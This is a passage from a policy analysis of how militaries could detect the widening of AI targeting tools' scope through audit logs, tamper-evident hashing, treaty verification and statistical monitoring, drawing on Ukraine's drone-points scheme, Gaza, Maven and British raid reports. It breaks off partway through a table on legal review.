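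The software's role in the decision has also grown. Fedorov said the military was rewarding units for using drones whose AI recommends targets as well as controlling the final approach, according to The Guardian's *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'*. Recommending a target, unlike steering towards one, is close to target nomination. The ministry says units already use more than 70 kinds of AI system to strike targets, and it wants AI on every front-line drone. It also says a human operator makes the final decision on what to attack, but this is the ministry's account of its own policy and does not show how often pilots reject a recommendation.

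### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine started the Army of Drones Bonus, or ePoints, in late 2024. Units earn points when they destroy a Russian target with a drone and provide video proof (Kabachynskyi, *How Ukraine Turned a Point-Based Rewards System Into an Effective Model*). They spend the points on new equipment in an online government market. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one submission in which the drone zooms in on a soldier's apparently lifeless face. By April 2026, 95% of drone units had joined, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026).

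The government changes the points as its priorities change. It raised the reward for killing an infantryman from 6 points to 12. It later announced that killing a drone operator would earn double the infantry reward, and it updated the "UAV crew" category (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*). The latest change came on 4 December 2026. Laichter (2026), in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*, reports that short-range air defence units will earn five times as many points for hitting a jet-powered drone as for a slower propeller-driven one.

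This could alter a pilot's choice of target. Suppose, as an invented example, that he has one drone left and can see a lorry and a soldier. The lorry is worth 8 points and he has a 60% chance of hitting it, so attacking it earns 4.8 points on average. The soldier is worth 6 points at a 70% chance, or 4.2 on average, so the lorry is the better choice. If the soldier's value rises to 12 points, attacking him earns 8.4 on average, and a pilot who wants points will choose him instead. Both are lawful targets throughout, and nobody has changed the rules of engagement or the drone's software.

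Fedorov, who had become defence minister, said personnel had become the priority about six months earlier, "and it paid off", The Kyiv Independent reported. The published totals support this claim only in part. For 2025, Delta recorded about 820,000 hits, almost 240,000 of them on personnel, or an average of 20,000 a month. In March 2026 Fedorov reported 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded. By November, verified strikes on troops had passed 51,000 in a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sets New Record With Over 51,000 Verified Strikes Against Russian Troops*.

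But personnel fell as a share of all hits, from 29% in 2025 to about 23% in March 2026, when Fedorov put the total at 151,200. If that total excludes people, the share was lower still. Units were hitting many more soldiers, but their hits on everything else grew faster. More drones, more units in the scheme and changes in Russian tactics could all have contributed, so the totals aren't enough to isolate the effect of the points. Changes in the war also affect the points, because the government raises the reward for whatever has become the bigger threat.

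The scheme began with drone strikes. Official orders have since extended it to artillery, reconnaissance and deliveries by robot, and the defence ministry has added snipers, mobile fire groups and army aviation.

### What the tally can reveal

Ukraine has a running public record of what its army hits, sorted by kind of target, including personnel, vehicles, weapons, shelters and drones. Few other wars have produced such a record. The number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria is classified, and Israel's published totals for Gaza don't separate commanders from junior fighters. Ukraine's monthly total rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. If a unit that had mostly struck artillery began striking shelters, anyone with access to the detailed entries could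 see the change.

The video requirement makes it harder to pad the figures the way Phoenix officials in Vietnam allegedly did. But a short clip may not show who the dead man was, and the same government sets the rewards, confirms the hits and publishes the totals.

The tally is least complete for the strikes that would matter most to an investigator. A crew that hit a civilian by mistake would have no reason to submit the video for points. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine records "every single hit", in remarks published by the President of Ukraine, but a record of rewarded hits would leave out those that nobody claimed. Changes to the categories also make the tally harder to compare over time. If drone operators used to count as infantry, a fall in infantry hits after the change might mean only that the ministry had started counting some of those hits in another category.

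The points could eventually affect the AI too. Delta stores reports of strikes and supplies most of the images that train Avengers. If a higher reward leads crews to film more infantry, developers will have more images of infantry to train on, and the software may get better at finding people without anyone deciding that it should. This is an inference from how these systems connect, and no public evidence shows that it has happened.

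### Russian drones over Kherson

Russia is responsible for the worst documented widening of drone targets in this war. Since July 2024, its drone operators have repeatedly attacked civilians on the right bank of the Dnipro river in Kherson province. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, concluded that the attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity and that their main purpose was to spread terror. The commission based its findings on more than 300 videos, over 600 Telegram posts and 91 interviews, according to The Kyiv Independent. Russia denies targeting civilians.

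The area under attack also grew. In May 2025 the commission described a stretch of more than 100 kilometres. By October it had found attacks along more than 300 kilometres, across three provinces. It concluded that the attacks were a coordinated effort to drive people from their homes (UN News, 2025).

These findings concern deliberate attacks by human operators, so they are not evidence that the use of an AI tool expanded beyond its original purpose. Even if some drones had software that could follow a marked target, a person would still have chosen to target the civilian. Blaming the software would shift attention away from the operators and the commanders who directed them.

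Russia does use related technology. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russia and Ukraine have increasingly focused on machine-vision drones since at least mid-2023, a year before the Kherson attacks began, but this timing does not show that the technology was involved in the attacks. To show mission expansion, an investigator would need evidence that Russian software was recommending or selecting targets, and that its target classes, settings or use had widened to include civilians.

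## What would a log have to record to reveal a change of scope?

To reveal mission expansion, an audit log would have to record why each target qualified for attack, as well as who approved it. Ukraine's tally of drone hits starts too late, since crews add to it only after they have struck something. A useful log would begin when the software recommends a target, and would include the target category, the cut-off score in force and the order the reviewer relied on.

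### Why a record of clicks is not enough

The simplest log records who approved which numbered item and when. If an officer accepts one Maven finding after another, this log looks the same whether the findings are artillery pieces or private houses.

A click also doesn't prove that the person had authority to approve. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented civilian case in which a firm says that a person approves every email its AI agent sends to outsiders. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user confirmed it on screen, but the separate server that issues the firm's permissions has no record of one for that recipient and attachment. If the server's records are complete, the firm's claim is false. Similarly, an officer may press "approve" on a type of target that no order lets him attack, and only a log that names the order would show the mismatch.

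*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a design for managing AI agents, treats a human decision as evidence in its own right. The record would include the approver's identity and authority, the information they were shown, their decision, the time and any changes they made.

A click log may even leave out whether AI contributed to a strike. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes that AI's role in civilian harm is almost impossible to establish across many cases. The Pentagon may be able to count the strikes that used AI internally. In June 2026 its chief digital and AI officer declared under oath that Grok, xAI's large language model, had contributed to Maven workflows that delivered more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets in 96 hours (*Civilian Protection in the Age of Military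 AI*, Just Security, 2026). But that figure may be the total for those four days rather than a count of strikes that used AI.

### The fields that bear on scope

| Field | What a change in it could show | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | New object classes or different training examples | Software |
| Score and cut-off score | Weaker matches are reaching the list | Software |
| Data sources | Records gathered for another purpose now feed the tool | Software |
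| Unit and place | The tool has moved to a new theatre | Software |
| Target category | Lower ranks or new kinds of object | Usually a person |
| Order relied on | Whether anyone authorised the new use | A person |
| Reviewer and rank | Approval has moved to more junior staff | Software, from the login |
| Review time | Checks have become shorter | Software |
| Other evidence opened | Reviewers are relying on the software alone | Software |
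| Outcome | Reviewers reject fewer targets, or different people are dying | People |

Recording a model version is useful only if the version leads to a description of what changed. By one account, Lavender's trainers used civil defence workers as examples of Hamas operatives, and a version number alone would not have revealed this. The log would need to point to the training examples and the trainers' definition of "operative". *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which describes software for checking compliance with the EU's AI Act, counts the absence of version information needed to reproduce a result as a gap in a log.

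The log would have to record each target's own score as well as the cut-off. If the cut-off falls from 90 to 70, a man who scores 76 is on the list only because of the change, whereas one who scores 95 would have qualified anyway. With both numbers, an inspector can identify everyone the change added. An officer who wanted to object to a lower cut-off would also need to know who those people were.

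Review time is easy to record but can be misleading. A file may stay open while the analyst answers the phone, and an analyst who studied a target yesterday may need only a few seconds today. Review time is easier to interpret if the log also records what other evidence the analyst opened.

The log should record rejected targets as well as approved ones. The Israeli army's figure of hundreds of rejected targets in Gaza means little without the number approved, and such a log would provide both.

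Specialists disagree about whether to keep a language model's reasoning traces, the text in which it works through a problem. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve them, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes them in its logging advice for developers of AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a working prototype that leaves them out, partly because they vary between model versions and suppliers' contracts may forbid keeping them. A trace might help to explain why a model picked out a lorry, but a change of scope can largely be detected without one, because the category and the order show whether lorries were within the tool's purpose.

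### One invented entry, before and after a rule change

The next table shows two entries from an invented log. Order 12 originally let a targeting cell nominate enemy company commanders who scored at least 90, with a major's approval and two other pieces of evidence. On 1 June headquarters issued version 2, which added fighters with no command role, lowered the cut-off to 70 and let captains approve nominations. It still required two other pieces of evidence.

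| Field | 28 May | 3 June |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Score / cut-off score | 94 / 90 | 76 / 70 |
| Data sources | Phone records, drone video | Phone records, drone video |
| Unit and place | Cell 4, northern district | Cell 4, northern district |
| Target category | Company commander | Fighter, no command role |
| Order relied on | Order 12, version 1 | Order 12, version 2 |
| Reviewer | Major | Captain |
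| Review time | 11 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Other evidence opened | Two intercepts, one informant's report | None |
| Decision | Approve | Approve |
| Result | Strike; staff confirmed the man's identity | Strike; no identity check |

A log of clicks alone would show two approvals and no sign of a change. In the fuller log, the lower cut-off, the new category and the more junior reviewer all match version 2 of the order, so they are ordered expansion. The missing evidence violates both versions of the order. If the cell made a habit of skipping that evidence, that would be unordered expansion, even though a valid order covered everything else the unit was doing.

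Software that checked the second entry against the current order would flag only the missing evidence. An inspector would also need version 1, or another record of the original scope, to see that the scope had changed. The log therefore has to give the order's version number, and headquarters has to keep superseded orders on file.

If the cell had begun nominating ordinary fighters before 1 June, the log entries would have listed version 1 beside a category it did not allow. One such entry could be a typing mistake, and one 40-second review could have an innocent explanation, so an inspector would want to analyse many entries together.

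### Making later edits visible

An officer facing an inquiry might change "fighter" to "commander" in the log. Tamper-evident logging lets an inspector detect such a change, though it doesn't prevent it. The method uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a record. Changing a single character of the record produces a different code, and nobody can work out the record from the code.

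1. The software writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It copies that hash into the second entry before calculating the second entry's hash. It continues in this way, so each entry contains the hash of the one before.
3. At fixed times, say every hour, it sends the latest hash to an outside body, such as an inspector general or a treaty organisation.
4. Months later, an inspector asks for the log, recalculates the hashes and compares them with those the outside body holds.

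If someone later edits the first entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the second. That person could hide the edit by recalculating every later hash, which a computer can do quickly, but the results would differ from the hashes deposited outside. Without the outside deposit, the method fails against whoever controls the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening genetic designs, explains that whoever controls the log can rewrite the chain from any point or cut off its end and still leave a valid chain.

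The cryptography is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces hash chains to work on time-stamping by Haber and Stornetta. Certificate Transparency, which keeps public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, applies a related design across the internet.

The outside body needs to see very little of the log. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' prototype, which records the actions of AI agents, a single 32-byte hash represents a whole batch of entries. The software produces it by combining the entries' hashes in pairs until one is left, so about ten hashes are enough to prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 1,000. Each entry also has its own encryption key, so a military using this design could let an inspector read three entries and keep the other 997 secret. The prototype stores the batch hashes on a public blockchain, but an institution that both sides trust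 could hold them instead.

In tests on artificial data, the prototype detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, with no false alarms. But a hash cannot show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it, or that staff logged everything. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. Zhao argues that completeness needs a separate check against a record that the system under scrutiny does not write.

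### Gubrud and Altmann's "glass box"

The best-known attempt to apply this idea to weapons is *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), which proposes checking attacks afterwards to make a ban on autonomous weapons enforceable. The same drone might fire on a person's command or by itself, depending on its software, and armed forces would consider an inspection of that software far too intrusive. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) adds that a state could load a different version soon after the inspectors left.

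For each attack, the control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", whose hardware and software anyone could examine, would store only the record's hash and the time of the command. A second glass box on the weapon would record when the weapon fired. The command would have to come before the shot to have caused it. A treaty organisation would collect the hashes during inspections and could later ask for the record of a particular attack and check it against its hash.

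In Altmann's 2024 account, the organisation would choose which attacks to check at random, or because something looked suspicious, such as a reaction too fast for a human operator. It would wait until the data no longer mattered to the fighting, which could take months. He expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks.

Each hash in the organisation's database comes with a time stamp, so a full set would reveal how many attacks a force had made and when. Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who broke into the database would find only "strings of gibberish", but that is true only of the hashes themselves. The force could hide the number and timing of its attacks by lodging one hash an hour, however many attacks it had made.

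A glass box's record would also miss most mission expansion, because its purpose is to prove that a person commanded each attack. At Barisha, it could have confirmed that a human commander called in the strike, but it would not have shown that software meant to alert analysts had begun to prompt attacks. The sealed record would have to include the scope fields to reveal that change.

The proposal has had little practical effect. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which published the scheme, conceded in its post *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that few people had noticed it. In 2024 Altmann wrote that the scheme still needed development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat.

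### What others have proposed since

Public designs for logging in military AI are mostly proposals. Wei and Shu's *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes a state-owned software layer that would record the model and its version, the prompts, the rules triggered, human interventions and outcomes. This would cover several of the scope fields, but the paper is conceptual and reports no working system. A vendor's proposal, *Building a Cryptographic Flight Recorder for Military AI*, would also record how long each human review took. The general principle has support in the defence industry. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, counts logging and auditing as part of traceability.

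Several bills in the US Congress would require records. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, introduced in 2026, calls for documentation and audit mechanisms for "high-consequence" uses of AI. These include lethal targeting, and a senior official, such as an under secretary of defense, would have to approve each use in writing (Senator Gillibrand's office, *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026 Section-by-Section Analysis*, 2026). If the approval stated what the tool was for, inspectors would have a baseline for judging whether its scope had changed. A bill from Senator Mark Kelly would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions.

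The House's draft of the annual defence bill would extend Directive 3000.09 to software for developing targets and recommending attacks, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The draft would also require such systems to be auditable. But Just Security found that the Senate bills offer little guidance on what information the military must keep to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision, so a log of clicks might be enough to comply.

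European law is more specific, but only for civilian systems. From December 2027, the AI Act will require many high-risk systems to record events automatically. *ComplianceAtlas* checks for fields giving the system's identity, the time, the input, the output, the operator and any risk flags. None of these corresponds to a target category or an order. Companies must keep the logs for at least six months, which would be far too short for a war, since the public learned of Maven's role at Barisha more than six years after the attack.

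### What a log would still miss

The people a log is meant to check usually choose the target category it records. An analyst who wants a nomination approved can enter a lookout as a commander, much as Phoenix Program officials allegedly listed dead villagers as Viet Cong officials. Hashing the log would not expose the false entry, because a hash only helps detect later changes.

Comparing the log with a record that somebody else keeps would catch some omissions. For air strikes, that record could be the squadron's list of weapons released. Every bomb on the list should have a log entry, and every approved target should have a bomb or a cancellation. But the comparison wouldn't expose a false target category, because a bomb that killed a lookout would still match the log entry for a "commander".

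People can also use a list outside the system that produced it. If an analyst copies 200 names into a spreadsheet and sends it to another unit, the log records nothing after the export. Similarly, when the XVIII Airborne Corps sent the locations of Russian forces to Ukraine, an American log would have contained the results only if the Ukrainians reported them.

When an expansion of scope is ordered, the log stays consistent because the entries change along with the order. An inspector may learn more by talking to the people who made the entries. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that a false written notification is easy to produce, but a false story is hard to keep consistent when an oversight committee can question the reviewers in private. They know of no direct test of this in classified oversight.

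Someone also has to read the log. In an October 2026 letter published by Representative Crow's office (2026), lawmakers told Defense Secretary Hegseth that Central Command's staff for preventing and investigating civilian harm had reportedly fallen from more than ten people to one. Spending five minutes on each of 13,000 targets in Iran would take that person about 27 forty-hour weeks.

### Secrecy, workload and bandwidth

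A log of every target, source and order would be extremely valuable to an enemy, so officers have good reason to worry about keeping one. If the military keeps the log and lodges only hashes outside, inspectors can't read the contents. The log could still be stolen, and it may gather in one place information that used to be scattered. Encrypting each entry with a separate key limits the damage from a partial leak, although a thief with the master key could read everything. The scheme could also fail at the end if a state refused, on grounds of secrecy, to hand over the original records. Altmann lists this among the unknowns.

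Workload is a more serious problem when time is short. The Cove, an Australian Army discussion forum, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to act on a recommendation from a partner's model that he cannot fully audit. Ten seconds of form-filling would take a ninth of that time.

Software can fill in most of the fields. For planned strikes, staff already record what a target does for the enemy and what legal questions it raises. For fleeting targets, a unit could enter the order once at the start of a shift, though an entry that nobody reconsiders is weaker evidence than a fresh one. William Bender, a retired US Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI planning tools need legislative oversight, but that controls should not constrain them unnecessarily. Automatic logging constrains them little, since in Bindschaedler and colleagues' tests it typically added 48 microseconds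 to each event.

Bandwidth is a problem mainly for video. The prototype added 512 bytes per event. An American official credited AI with a capacity of 5,000 targets a day, which would add about 2.6 megabytes, roughly the size of one phone photograph. The video could stay on local disks, and the unit would send only a 32-byte code. If jamming cut the link, it could send the code later. Until then, someone with control of the log could alter, undetected, any entry written since the unit last sent a code.

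### Support grades

Logs with scope fields get the middle grade because they would have recorded relevant evidence in a real case, but no public case shows a log revealing mission expansion. In Gaza, officers described checks of about 20 seconds, and some units reportedly confirmed Lavender's output while others did not. Fields for review time and other evidence would have recorded both practices. The public learned of them because soldiers talked to journalists.

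The closest precedent is the Phoenix database. Decades later, it showed that staff had added most of the names late, but it could not show how many of those people had really been Viet Cong officials.

Hash chains with an outside deposit get the lowest grade. The cryptography works, but no known case of mission expansion has depended on whether someone altered a log.

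## Can statistics on a system's output give early warning?

Statistics can reveal some expansions within days, long before anyone could read every log entry. They work best when the mix of targets changes suddenly and the people monitoring it know what it should be. They can't show why the mix changed or whether anyone approved it. No public case shows a military catching the expansion of an AI targeting tool this way, although officers at a British headquarters noticed something comparable in raid reports in 2011.

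### What a lower cut-off does to the numbers

In an invented example, software scores 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters and the rest civilians. A strict cut-off flags 50% of the fighters and 0.1% of the civilians, and a looser one flags 80% and 1%.

| | Strict cut-off | Looser cut-off | Added by the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 15,000 | 24,000 | 9,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 970 | 9,700 | 8,730 |
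| Total flagged | 15,970 | 33,700 | 17,730 |
| Share who are fighters | 94% | 71% | 51% |

The list roughly doubles, while the number of wrong entries rises tenfold. Civilians outnumber fighters by more than 30 to one, so flagging even 1% of them adds thousands of names. Only slightly more than half of the people added are fighters.

Nobody would see the problem from the total alone. A general might find a list of 33,700 names reassuring because that is close to the real number of fighters, but 9,700 of the people listed are civilians and 6,000 fighters are missing.

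The scores of the people on the list would reveal the change. More than half of them would now fall in a range where no one on the list had scored the week before. A chart of all 1,000,000 scores would not change, because the software still scores everyone the same way as before.

The approval rate is harder to interpret. If careful reviewers rejected every civilian and nobody else, they would approve 94% of the strict list and 71% of the looser one. An approval rate that stayed at 94% after the cut-off dropped would therefore be a warning sign. Reviewers would be approving about 31,700 people from a list with only 24,000 fighters, so at least 7,600 of those approved would be civilians.

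Review time per name would probably fall too. If staff spent two minutes on each name on the strict list, the same working hours would allow 57 seconds for each name on the looser one.

| Indicator | How expansion could move it | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations per day | A wider category supplies more names | An offensive, or more analysts |
| Mix of target categories | Junior fighters make up a larger share | The enemy's commanders are dead or in hiding |
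| Scores of nominated people | Weaker matches reach the list | A new model version scores everyone differently |
| Approval rate | It falls if reviewers are careful | The quality of intelligence changes |
| Review time | The list outgrows the staff | Reviewers gain experience |
| Share of targets that software proposed | A planning tool starts to find targets | Older target lists run out |

Each indicator can move for a harmless reason, so it makes sense to watch several together. A surge in nominations is normal during an offensive, but it is more worrying if scores and review times fall in the same week.

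### Control charts

Factories use control charts to tell a real change in a process from ordinary variation. The chart has a centre line at the normal value and limits on either side, usually three standard deviations away. For a proportion, University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the upper limit as

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the normal proportion and n is the number of items in the sample.

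Suppose a targeting cell makes 140 nominations a week, and 10% of them are normally junior fighters. The standard deviation of the weekly share is about 2.5 percentage points, so the upper limit, three standard deviations above 10%, is about 17.6%. Chance alone would push the share above that limit in roughly one week in 300. If the cell began to nominate junior fighters more freely and their share rose to 25%, a typical week would have 35 of them instead of 14, and the chart would almost certainly signal in the first week.

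If an offensive tripled the cell's nominations to 420, and 42 of them were junior fighters, the share of junior fighters would still be 10% and there would be no alarm. This is the main advantage of charting the mix of nominations instead of the volume.

Control charts are slower to pick up small changes. If the junior share rose only to 15%, the chart would raise an alarm in about one week in five. Analysts can add rules that flag patterns such as eight weeks in a row above the centre line. These rules catch smaller shifts, but *P Charts*, an NCSS software manual, warns that they also produce more false alarms. False alarms also add up across a large force. If 50 cells each kept five charts with the error rate in this example, headquarters would get a false alarm almost every week.

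Very large samples create a different problem, because almost any real change in the war will cross a three-sigma limit. Ukraine reported 151,200 drone hits for March 2026. With that many hits, the limits would be only about a third of a percentage point above and below the previous year's 29% share for personnel. The fall to about 23% would have set off an alarm, even though units were hitting more soldiers than before.

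### Choosing what counts as normal

Targeting cells rarely have a useful peacetime baseline, because they nominate few real targets before a war and their exercises use invented enemies. They could calculate the limits from the first weeks of fighting, but the baseline would then include any expansion that began on the first day. In Gaza, the Israeli army widened its orders within hours of the Hamas attack, so a baseline drawn from October 2023 would have included the wider targeting.

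The alternative, which University of Minnesota Morris calls "control to standard", sets the normal value in advance. A military could take that value from its orders. If an order forbids nominating junior fighters, a single such nomination violates it, and no statistics are needed. A chart is more useful when an order permits a category only in exceptional cases, or when earlier practice is the only baseline for judging whether the system's scope has changed.

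Whoever keeps the chart also has to avoid updating the baseline too often. If a cell recalculated it every month, the junior share could rise by one percentage point a month, from 10% to 22% in a year, without ever looking unusual compared with the previous month.

A change in the enemy can produce the same alarm as a change in the rules. If a cell kills half the commanders in its district, junior fighters will make up more of the remaining enemy force, and their share of the cell's targets may rise even if the rules stay the same. Headquarters can check whether neighbouring cells facing the same enemy show a similar rise, and whether the rise began on the date of a new order or model version. Neither check is conclusive, because neighbouring cells may have expanded their targeting at the same time, and an enemy may change its tactics in the same week as an order.

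Someone outside the cell should see the charts, because the cell may regard its new practice as normal. Probasco and colleagues recommend frequent or continuous assessment of units that use decision support systems, and suggest that commanders share performance figures with data scientists, evaluation specialists or operations analysts.

### Drift in the data and a change of purpose

Companies that run machine-learning models watch for drift, which occurs when the data reaching a model no longer resemble the data it learned from. A drift detector compares recent data with a reference sample and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a set threshold.

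One popular measure, the population stability index, divides the data into bins, multiplies the change in each bin's share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, and adds up the results. Companies commonly treat a total above 0.2 as drift. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested this index and four other detectors on a standard dataset about adults' incomes. In 30-day simulations with no drift, the index raised a false alarm every day with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150, and on fewer than two with 200.

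The index would therefore work poorly for a cell with 140 nominations a week. It would also miss the change in the control-chart example, because a rise in the junior share from 10% to 25% gives a value of about 0.16, below the usual threshold.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, did better. It averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days at every sample size and detected up to 90% of days with strong drift. Singh also concludes that stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but miss more real drift. That trade-off is familiar in statistics, but this experiment is weak evidence for it because the detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without the stricter thresholds.

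Even a correct alarm does not identify the cause of the drift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service whose customers seem to be listening less. They may be losing interest, or a database fault may be replacing their listening counts with zeros. In a war, phones in a district could seem inactive because people have fled or because an intelligence feed has failed.

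Guessing the cause of drift wrongly can lead to a larger error than ignoring the drift. When Leest and colleagues simulated a real change in customers' behaviour, estimates of the model's performance were off by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 if the method assumed a data fault, and by 0.12 if it assumed that nothing had changed.

A change of purpose is different from both of these causes. Snow in Ukraine changed Maven's images drastically, but soldiers were still using the software to look for tanks. When the XVIII Airborne Corps began using Maven for targeting in 2020, the images could have stayed the same while their use changed. Lowering a cut-off score does not alter the incoming data. Drift detectors can help detect expansions that bring in new data, such as a move to another theatre, but are likely to miss those that do not.

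Some newer methods are even less suited to detecting mission expansion because they deliberately ignore harmless drift. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, describe one that works in three steps:

1. Engineers train a model that can produce many slightly different versions of its own answers.
2. They run it on familiar data and record how often the versions disagree with the main answer.
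3. After deployment, they measure disagreement on new data and raise an alarm if it is unusually high.

The method works without anyone supplying the correct answers, and it is designed not to raise an alarm when the data change but the model remains accurate. That is sensible in a hospital, one of the settings where Nguyen and colleagues tested it. But a vehicle detector may be just as accurate on fuel lorries as on missile launchers. In that case, the method would not be expected to raise an alarm if a unit without permission to attack lorries began nominating them as targets.

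Other methods use a few verified answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a model to generate most of the answers and a small verified sample, needed in every round of monitoring, to correct for the model's bias. The Israeli army's reported hand check of Lavender's names suggests that regular samples are feasible, but a loose definition of "Hamas operative" in the check would bias the corrected figures too.

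*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) deals with the false alarms that build up under repeated testing. It treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that a model's error rate is within its limit. If the claim is true and the bets are fair, the chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20 is at most 5%, however long the betting continues. A headquarters could monitor the share of junior fighters among nominations in the same way, using only the categories in the log, without knowing whether each person was categorized correctly.

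None of these methods has an established military version. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers, calls best practice "nascent" even for mainly civilian systems. Its list of unsolved problems includes detecting drift and tracking how people and AI systems influence each other. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) want militaries to monitor AI after deployment and warn that models advising commanders may drift without operators noticing. They propose that researchers help define performance thresholds, which do not yet exist.

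### The British raid reports

The closest real case involved no AI. The Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan's *Summary of N1466's Evidence Heard During Concerns and Complaints Part 2* gives the testimony of an officer who oversaw operations at UK Special Forces headquarters. In February 2011, a staff member read out results showing that troops on a raid meant to detain insurgents had killed nine people and recovered three weapons.

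The officer, whom the inquiry calls N1466, could think of innocent explanations for one such ratio. But similar ratios kept appearing, and they were unusual compared with the figures of earlier units doing the same job. Insurgents were also resisting less often, so he expected fewer deaths.

In April he had two officers go back through the reports. According to a statement published by the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan, the reviewer looked for abnormal ratios and for people killed after troops had secured a compound. He counted 10 incidents in which troops sent a man back into a building to help clear it and then killed him, typically reporting that the man had reached for a weapon. The reviewer's superior, N1788, raised the count to 11 but later accepted that one operation he had added probably did not involve this tactic.

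N1466 testified that people tend to give colleagues the benefit of the doubt in each separate case, but that seeing the incidents together was "a very strong alarm bell ringing". He was also surprised that the commander in Afghanistan, who was much closer to the raids, seemed unaware of the pattern.

N1788 interpreted the figures differently. In the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan's *Summary of N1788's Evidence Heard During Concerns and Complaints Part 2*, he says the ratio of deaths to weapons did not by itself indicate poor practice. The review had also left out the other raids of the period, so it could not show how common the problem was. He agreed the figures were concerning, but thought they showed an inefficient tactic and no evidence of illegality.

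Both men's positions are statistically reasonable. A recurring pattern that earlier units did not show needs an explanation, but a count of suspicious deaths can't establish whether a particular man reached for a gun. That would have required investigating the individual raids. According to N1466, headquarters did not refer the matter to the military police. He went to them himself in 2015, after learning that the problem had continued at least into 2013. These are witnesses' accounts, not findings by the inquiry.

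### What public figures from Gaza and Maven can show

A chart of daily volume would have raised an alarm at the start of the Gaza war, but it would have revealed little about the role of software or of wider target categories, because the army was still mostly working through targets it had already approved. Outsiders can't chart the mix of targets, because the army's public totals don't break it down.

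Charts kept inside the army would have shown a jump in the share of junior targets, but senior commanders had ordered that change and already knew about it. Charts could have been more useful for revealing practices that commanders may not have ordered, such as units skipping the confirmation of Lavender's output. A chart of daily additions by each officer would probably also have revealed the junior officer who said he once added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system.

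His reason, a drop in that day's attacks, also shows a danger in monitoring volume. If commanders treat a lower daily total as a failure, tracking that total to detect expansion may instead encourage it.

For Maven, the best public data series is the daily number of Russian positions that the XVIII Airborne Corps sent to Ukraine. If 70 a day had been normal, a standard control chart for counts would have had an upper limit of about 95. The busiest day, with 267, would have set off an alarm even if the kinds of vehicle at those positions had not changed.

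In Iran, volume could have misled in the opposite direction, because the number of strikes fell after the first day while Maven may have begun to find a larger share of the targets. The share of targets that software first proposed would have tracked that change, but the Pentagon has not published that figure.

### Support grades

Monitoring a system's output gets the middle grade. Officers' accounts from Gaza describe changes in review time, confirmation and the number of names. Someone charting these figures could have noticed the changes, but no public evidence shows that anyone found them that way. The British case shows that figures can alert a headquarters, but it does not justify the highest grade because it involved no targeting tool and the witnesses disagree about what the figures meant.

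Drift detection also gets the middle grade, but only for moves to a new theatre. Maven's accuracy fell sharply in the Philippines and Ukraine, which is the kind of change a drift detector is designed to pick up. But the team already knew that the software was being used in new theatres.

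## Would legal review, inspection or parliament catch it?

Legal review, inspection and parliament would probably miss most mission expansion in decision support systems. These checks start when a military adopts a weapon, prepares a strike or hears a complaint. Only one of the rules below starts a check just because the intended targets change, and it covers autonomous weapons, not software that advises people.

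| Check | What starts it | What the reviewers see | Would new targets start it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons review | A new or modified weapon, means or method | Design, tests and expected use | Only if lawyers treat the new use as a new method |
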